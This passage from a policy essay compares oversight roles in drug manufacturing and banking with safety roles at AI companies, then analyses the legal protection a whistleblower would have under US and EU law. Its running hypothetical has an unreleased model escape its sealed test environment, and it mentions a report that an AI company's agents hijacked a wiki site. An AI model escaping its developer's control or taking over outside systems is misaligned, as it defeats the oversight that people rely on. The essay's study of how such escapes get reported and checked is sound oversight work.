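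All 26 received a share of the settlement, from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of about $3 million. Many still thought the money was small compared with the years they had spent and the careers they had lost. They said that money had not been their motive, and only six had set out to bring this kind of lawsuit. People may prefer not to admit to a financial motive, but most of the 26 weren't looking for a payment, so it can't have drawn them into reporting.

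The sample leaves out people whose cases failed and people whose managers listened, and most of the cases concerned illegal marketing or pricing rather than factory quality. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often drug companies ignore warnings. But most of these people had told their company first, as had most of the insiders who received SEC awards.

### Chief risk officers in banks

A chief risk officer measures how much a bank could lose and tells its executives and directors when the risk is too great. Depending on the bank, she may be able to refuse a large loan or stop a trader from exceeding a limit, but the chief executive or the board can usually overrule her. Her role is closer to that of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group than to that of a Qualified Person.

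Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether the risk officer's standing matters. They built an annual index for more than 70 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, was among the five best paid, and earned close to what the chief executive did. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included directors with banking experience.

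They measured danger mainly by "tail risk", the average fall in the bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher score one year had lower tail risk the next, and earned more on their assets. Those that scored well before the 2008 crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. A strong risk function therefore did not seem to reduce profit, at least over a period that included a crash.

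But banks choose how much status to give their risk officers, and a board's caution could lead it both to pay its risk officer well and to avoid reckless lending. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes differences that never change but not the effect of a new chief executive who promotes the risk officer and cuts risky lending in the same year. The index also measures pay, rank and board attention rather than a power to block, so the result supports giving safety staff seniority more directly than it supports giving them a veto.

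### HBOS and Lehman Brothers

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, where his job was to check that its divisions followed the regulator's rules. He later told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004 and replaced him with a sales manager who had no background in risk management.

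Moore alleged that HBOS had dismissed him for his warnings. The bank brought in its auditor, KPMG, which rejected his account, and the regulator accepted KPMG's finding. HBOS settled his legal claim on terms that kept him silent. In 2008 the bank nearly collapsed, and Lloyds TSB took it over with the help of public money. When Moore's evidence became public in February 2009, Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the same regulator, though he denied the allegations.

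In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that HBOS had deliberately given its risk managers lower status than the divisions they were supposed to check. The report supports Moore's general complaint, but his warnings were mainly about sales to ordinary customers, and most of the losses came from corporate and foreign lending, so keeping him might not have saved the bank. Even so, firing someone who objects to one danger may discourage colleagues from objecting to others.

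Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008, moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, out of her post in 2007. Its executives also raised the bank's risk limits and exceeded them. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, criticised these decisions but concluded in 2010 that they were business judgments for which the executives were probably not liable. The limits were Lehman's own, so no law stopped its executives from changing them.

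Regulators have since strengthened the role of chief risk officer. EU law has barred banks since 2013 from removing the head of risk management without the approval of the directors who supervise management. Large American banks must have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. In Britain, regulators approve the person who holds the job and can penalise them personally for serious failures. But these rules depend on enforcement. Silicon Valley Bank went without a chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022 and failed in March 2023.

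### What AI companies have

Drug-quality staff have kept their powers for decades, despite failures like Cidra, because those powers are backed by law, a written standard and outside inspectors as well as company policy. In Europe, a named person also answers for each decision. The table compares these powers with those of bank risk officers and with the two clearest examples of a power to stop a release at an AI company.

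| | Drug-quality staff | Bank risk officers | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | US regulation and EU directive | Law requires the post but not a veto | Agreements with two attorneys general | Company policy |
| Written standard | Specifications approved by a regulator | Mostly limits set by the bank, within legal capital rules | OpenAI's own framework, though the committee can be stricter | Anthropic's own policy |
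| Personal duty | On a named person in the EU; mostly on the unit in the US | On a named person in Britain | None known beyond a director's ordinary duties | A named officer, answerable to the company |
| Outside inspection | Regulators inspect factories and records | Supervisors examine banks regularly | Attorneys general can enforce the agreements but do not routinely inspect models | Outside reviewers, under rules written by Anthropic |

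The written standard is the hardest of these to copy. A quality unit can reject a tablet at 86% of its dose without an argument about values, because the company and the FDA agreed on a 90% minimum beforehand. No regulator has approved a comparable limit for how often a model may help with a cyberattack. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient under a standard it had written itself and was still working out. An AI company could still give a named person a narrower duty, like the Qualified Person's. That person would certify that staff ran every test in the published framework on the final version of the model and that the results were within the framework's limits. Someone else would have to decide whether those limits were strict enough.

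That person would also need access to the original test results, as would an inspector, given what happened at Ranbaxy. After the Hugging Face incident, METR had access to OpenAI's records for six days at the company's invitation, whereas the FDA can enter a drug factory without being invited. The closest equivalent for AI is in the EU, where the AI Act allows the AI Office to demand documents, test the most powerful models itself and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw one from the European market. Those powers were due to begin only in August 2026, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

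A refusal would also matter more at an AI company. A drug company can lose one batch and sell the next, and a quality manager who rejects batches regularly gets used to doing it. An AI company releases only a few major models a year, and each matters to its revenue and competitive position. Refusing to certify one would be closer to Eckard's recommendation to shut down all of Cidra than to rejecting an ordinary batch.

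California's SB 53 could already give such a role some legal force, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If a company's framework required a named officer to certify each model before release, releasing a model without that certification would be illegal. The company could still rewrite its framework to remove that requirement, but it would have to publish and explain the change.

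## Who may be told: managers, regulators, outside evaluators or the public

Almost everyone in this debate would let a worker warn her manager. They disagree about who else she may tell when the warning contains trade secrets, or details that could help someone do harm.

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco works for a company that SB 53 treats as a large frontier developer. She runs an unreleased model 50 times in a sealed copy of its test environment, and it escapes in three of the runs. The company plans to let all its staff use the model next week. Nobody has been hurt, and the company's safety framework sets no limit on escapes of this kind, so the company has not clearly broken a rule. She tells her manager, then California's attorney general, a member of Congress, an outside evaluator and finally a journalist.

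### The five recipients

California law probably treats her as a covered employee, and a model's escape from its developer's control is one of the dangers SB 53 recognises. But she must also have reasonable cause to believe that an escape could cause harm on the catastrophic scale the law requires. Her test shows that the model can escape, but it doesn't show what the model would do afterwards. She would be safer if she also had results showing that it can break into well-protected systems.

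Under S. 1792, a U.S. Senate bill, an employee's first warning to her manager about a danger may not be protected, because the company has not yet failed to respond to it. She might avoid this problem by reporting a security vulnerability instead, which the bill also covers. A court might agree that a test environment has such a vulnerability if the model could copy itself from there to an outside computer.

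Suppose an employee reports a problem with an environment, and her manager says the team will fix it after the launch. She can now report that poor response too, which strengthens her position under S. 1792 when she writes to California's attorney general. The bill covers reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" but doesn't specify whether a state agency counts. SB 53 names the state's attorney general.

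S. 1792 covers disclosures to any member of Congress, while SB 53 covers disclosures to a "federal authority", which LawAI thinks may not include a member of Congress. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who give information to a public body that is holding a hearing or investigation, but only if the information concerns illegal conduct.

Neither California's statutes nor S. 1792 covers the evaluator or the journalist.

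If she did the same work in an EU country, she would need reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law that had happened or was very likely to happen. The most obvious duty to cite is the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks, but the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain whether the duty already applies to this one. The directive's preamble also lists elected officials and civil society organisations as possible recipients of a public disclosure. A private conversation with a politician or a non-profit evaluator might therefore have to meet the same conditions as an interview with a newspaper.

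| Who she tells | Would California law protect her? | Would S. 1792 protect her, if it passed? | Would the EU directive protect her in an EU country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes, if she reasonably believes the escape could be catastrophic | Uncertain for a first warning | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach; uncertain for an unreleased model |
| California's attorney general (in the EU, the AI Office) | Yes, on the same condition | Probably, once the company has responded badly | Yes, on the same condition, with the same uncertainty |
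| A member of Congress (in the EU, a member of parliament) | Uncertain | Yes, once the company has responded badly | Uncertain; probably only under the conditions for going public |
| An outside evaluator | No | No | Uncertain; probably only under the conditions for going public |
| A journalist | No | No | Only under the conditions for going public, and only for a suspected breach |
| Any of the five, if she is a contractor | No, unless a court treats her as an employee | Same as above if the AI company pays her; uncertain if another firm does | Same as above |

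In California, a whistleblower who is a contractor has almost none of the protection an employee has. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee, but she would have to blow the whistle before knowing whether the court would agree.

S. 1792 covers contractors, but it might not protect a worker who is paid by a testing firm and lent to an AI company if she warns the AI company's manager, who could fix the problem. The bill protects reports to a supervisor or responsible colleague at "the employer", which in her case means the testing firm. The EU directive covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, so working through a testing firm would make little difference there.

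### Trade secrets

A law against retaliation protects a researcher's job, but her employer could still sue her for disclosing a trade secret. Her report might describe how the company isolates its models, or the training method that made one of them good at escaping.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". People can also include secrets in a court filing if they file it under seal, which keeps it from the public. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees.

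The researcher suspects a danger rather than a violation. SB 53 might bar the company from firing her for telling the attorney general, but the federal act gives her no immunity for disclosing secrets in the same report. She could argue that a lawsuit over those secrets was itself retaliation, though a court might not agree. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger.

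She may have more protection than she realises, because a suspicion is enough. For example, the leaky environment might breach SB 53 if the company's published framework promises secure testing. A lawyer could spot such a breach, and she could probably share the secret details with the lawyer to find out.

The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to evaluators or journalists, and it doesn't excuse breaking into a computer system to collect evidence. An employee may also have to prove that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the employee had not yet established the facts entitling him to immunity.

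### When a worker may go public

The EU directive protects a worker who goes public in two situations. In the first, she has already reported to an authority, either directly or after trying her employer, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. In the second, she can skip these steps because she has reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

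- the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage;
- reporting to the authority would risk retaliation;
- the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because officials are colluding with the company.

The launch is next week, so the researcher can't wait three months. She would have to argue that the danger is imminent, and a judge might not accept that three escapes from a sealed copy meet that standard. She would also need to suspect a breach, because the directive doesn't cover lawful dangers, even in an emergency.

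If she meets the conditions, she does not violate her duty of confidentiality as long as she reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. This protection would probably cover telling a newspaper that the model escaped in three runs out of 50, but publishing the method the model used would be much harder to justify.

American law already protects some federal employees who take warnings to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency was cancelling overnight missions shortly after warning marshals of a possible hijacking plot. The agency later fired him for disclosing sensitive security information. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for him because the agency's regulations prohibited the disclosure but no act of Congress did. The ruling shows that a legislature can protect people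 who warn the press of danger, even when the information is sensitive. It doesn't settle whether Congress should extend that protection to disclosures of a private company's secrets.

### What the recipients could do

The manager understands the test and may be able to postpone the launch, but she is also the person most likely to have a stake in the launch.

California's attorney general can investigate and has already subpoenaed OpenAI. A whistleblower therefore has less need to take documents, because she can tell investigators which test records to ask for. But if the company has broken no law, he has no clear mandate to act on her report. LawAI also says that his office and the state's Office of Emergency Services need access to specialists who can evaluate such warnings. SB 53 divides the work awkwardly, because companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services while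 covered employees send warnings about dangers that break no law to the attorney general.

LawAI found in January 2026 that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testers who could understand the researcher's results, but it is part of a standards agency, not a regulator. It might count as a "federal authority" under California law, yet it may not be a "regulatory or law enforcement agency" under S. 1792. The bill could therefore protect her if she reported to an agency with little AI expertise, but not if she reported to the center, which is best able to check her claim.

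A member of Congress cannot stop the launch, but can ask the company about it and draw attention to the problem. Committees can demand evidence and hold hearings. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents on 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that policymakers needed reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A warning from inside a company could supply this information, though Congress would probably need outside experts to interpret it.

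Telling Congress a secret also risks making it public. The Constitution protects members from being sued or prosecuted for what they say in debate, so the company would have no legal remedy against a senator who read the researcher's report aloud in the chamber.

Journalists have no official power, but publicity can work faster than an investigation. OpenAI dropped its threat to departing employees' equity within a day of press coverage. According to Nolan, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months but did not disclose it until independent researchers revealed it. The disadvantage is that neither the researcher nor the company controls what a journalist publishes.

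### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have technical skill that most officials lack, and some now work inside AI companies, where their rights come from contracts with those companies. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation organisations from retaliation, even if they take part in a government investigation. If an evaluator passed the researcher's warning to the attorney general, the company could end the evaluator's access.

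In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and said their role should include reporting incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the following month that a team from METR had started to receive this access. In an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and they expected later work to have different terms.

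OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Two of the agreements would directly affect the researcher if she worked at OpenAI.

One is with Transluce, a non-profit research lab that will spend six weeks studying OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff involved and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, so it could not tell the public about the researcher's model before release, even if it confirmed her finding. But it can take concerns directly to the Safety and Security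 Committee, which will also receive its complete findings and can halt a release. Telling Transluce might therefore do more to delay the launch than telling a newspaper.

The other is with Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The researcher's account would therefore be a lead for Apollo to check rather than evidence it could publish. This rule is a sensible way to prevent mistakes, but Apollo might need further access from OpenAI to repeat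 her test.

None of these published terms explicitly allows an employee to bring a concern to an evaluator without her manager's permission. After the October 2026 dismissals, a cautious employee would want written assurance that she can do so.

Evaluators can keep secrets reasonably well. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the people testing an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename. New staff practise deflecting questions in mock conversations. METR also forbids staff to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, so an evaluator who followed the rules would not make the researcher's warning public.

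These precautions cannot remove the risk of theft. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and tried to reach internal data in May through a part of its system that it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

Critics doubt that outside evaluators can be a real check on AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom) quotes someone at METR who describes it and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced". These are good reasons not to make evaluators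 the only people a worker may tell, but they matter less if the evaluator's job is to check a warning and pass it to someone with power over the release.

### The company's worry and the insider's worry

A company may accept each of these recipients separately and still worry about the total number, because each one could leak the method of escape. Some of them could not judge whether the method was dangerous to repeat. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or, like details of training, is commercially sensitive. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which calls for much stronger whistleblower protection, also accepts that transparency sometimes reduces security.

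Different recipients need different amounts of detail. Suppose a company is about to launch a model that has escaped. The attorney general needs to know that it escaped, how often, and where the records are. An evaluator needs the method to repeat the test. A legislator can ask why the launch is going ahead without knowing the method or the training details. A law could protect only the information that a recipient reasonably needs, similar to the EU directive's test of whether a disclosure was necessary. But if courts applied such a limit strictly, a frightened employee could lose all her protection by attaching one unnecessary page. It would be fairer to judge her disclosure by what seemed necessary to her at the time.

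The insider, by contrast, worries that none of the channels will work. Her manager has already said no. The attorney general may have no law to enforce, and the company's staff may be using the model by the time a congressional office has found an expert. She may not trust the company's own procedure either. Transformer criticised the original version of OpenAI's policy for giving little detail about the protections for people who used it. If every authorised channel fails, she may see going to the press as the only responsible choice.

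Companies can answer that a refusal doesn't prove a channel has failed, because the researcher may be wrong. Three escapes in 50 runs might come from a flaw in her copy of the environment that the real one doesn't have. That possibility is a reason to have someone independent check her result instead of leaving the decision with the manager who wants to launch.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to escape human control. Private assurances from evaluators therefore cannot replace public evidence that other scientists can examine. This argument supports requiring companies to publish their evidence more than it supports protecting leaks. If companies regularly published how often their models escaped in tests, researchers would have less need to go to journalists.

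### Proposals for a better channel

One proposal is a government office with enough expertise to judge technical warnings. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar clearinghouse, which would receive evidence of dangerous AI capabilities from developers and others who found it, then pass important reports to agencies that could respond. A model's ability to escape would be a natural subject for such an office, but employees who contacted the office would still need legal protection.

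US intelligence agencies offer a precedent for handling secret warnings. An employee with an "urgent concern" can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency must send it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. An equivalent office for AI could see a researcher's full evidence without making it public. But the process can take three weeks, which would be too slow for a launch next week unless the office could also ask for a short delay.

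A secure hotline would be cheaper to set up. California's attorney general already runs a whistleblower hotline, and the EU's AI Office has an encrypted reporting tool. The EU tool has an advantage because its reports go to the office that supervises the models. A general hotline would need specialists to handle reports, or the person who answered would have to pass the details to another agency.

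Independent advice would help an employee before she told anyone. The EU directive requires member countries to give the public access to free, independent advice about whistleblowing. In the United States, AIWI directs AI insiders to free lawyers. It has also offered a service, Third Opinion, that lets insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The researcher could ask whether three escapes in 50 is an alarming rate without naming the model or explaining how it got out. A lawyer could then help her choose whom to tell and leave out what that person doesn't need to know. Good advice might also stop a mistaken warning before it harmed anyone's reputation.

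The last proposal is to protect employees who raise concerns with outside evaluators. Charlie Bullock's doubts about protecting disclosures to private organisations are reasonable if employees could choose any group. A narrower rule could cover only evaluators who already have a confidentiality agreement with the company. The company would promise not to punish staff for raising safety concerns with them, and the evaluators could take serious warnings to the board or a regulator, but not to the press. Companies could write this into their access agreements now. They would still choose the evaluators, so a legislature might eventually need to set standards of independence and stop companies from ending an evaluator's access for passing on a warning. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even well-designed evaluations may achieve little if their findings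 do not affect decisions.
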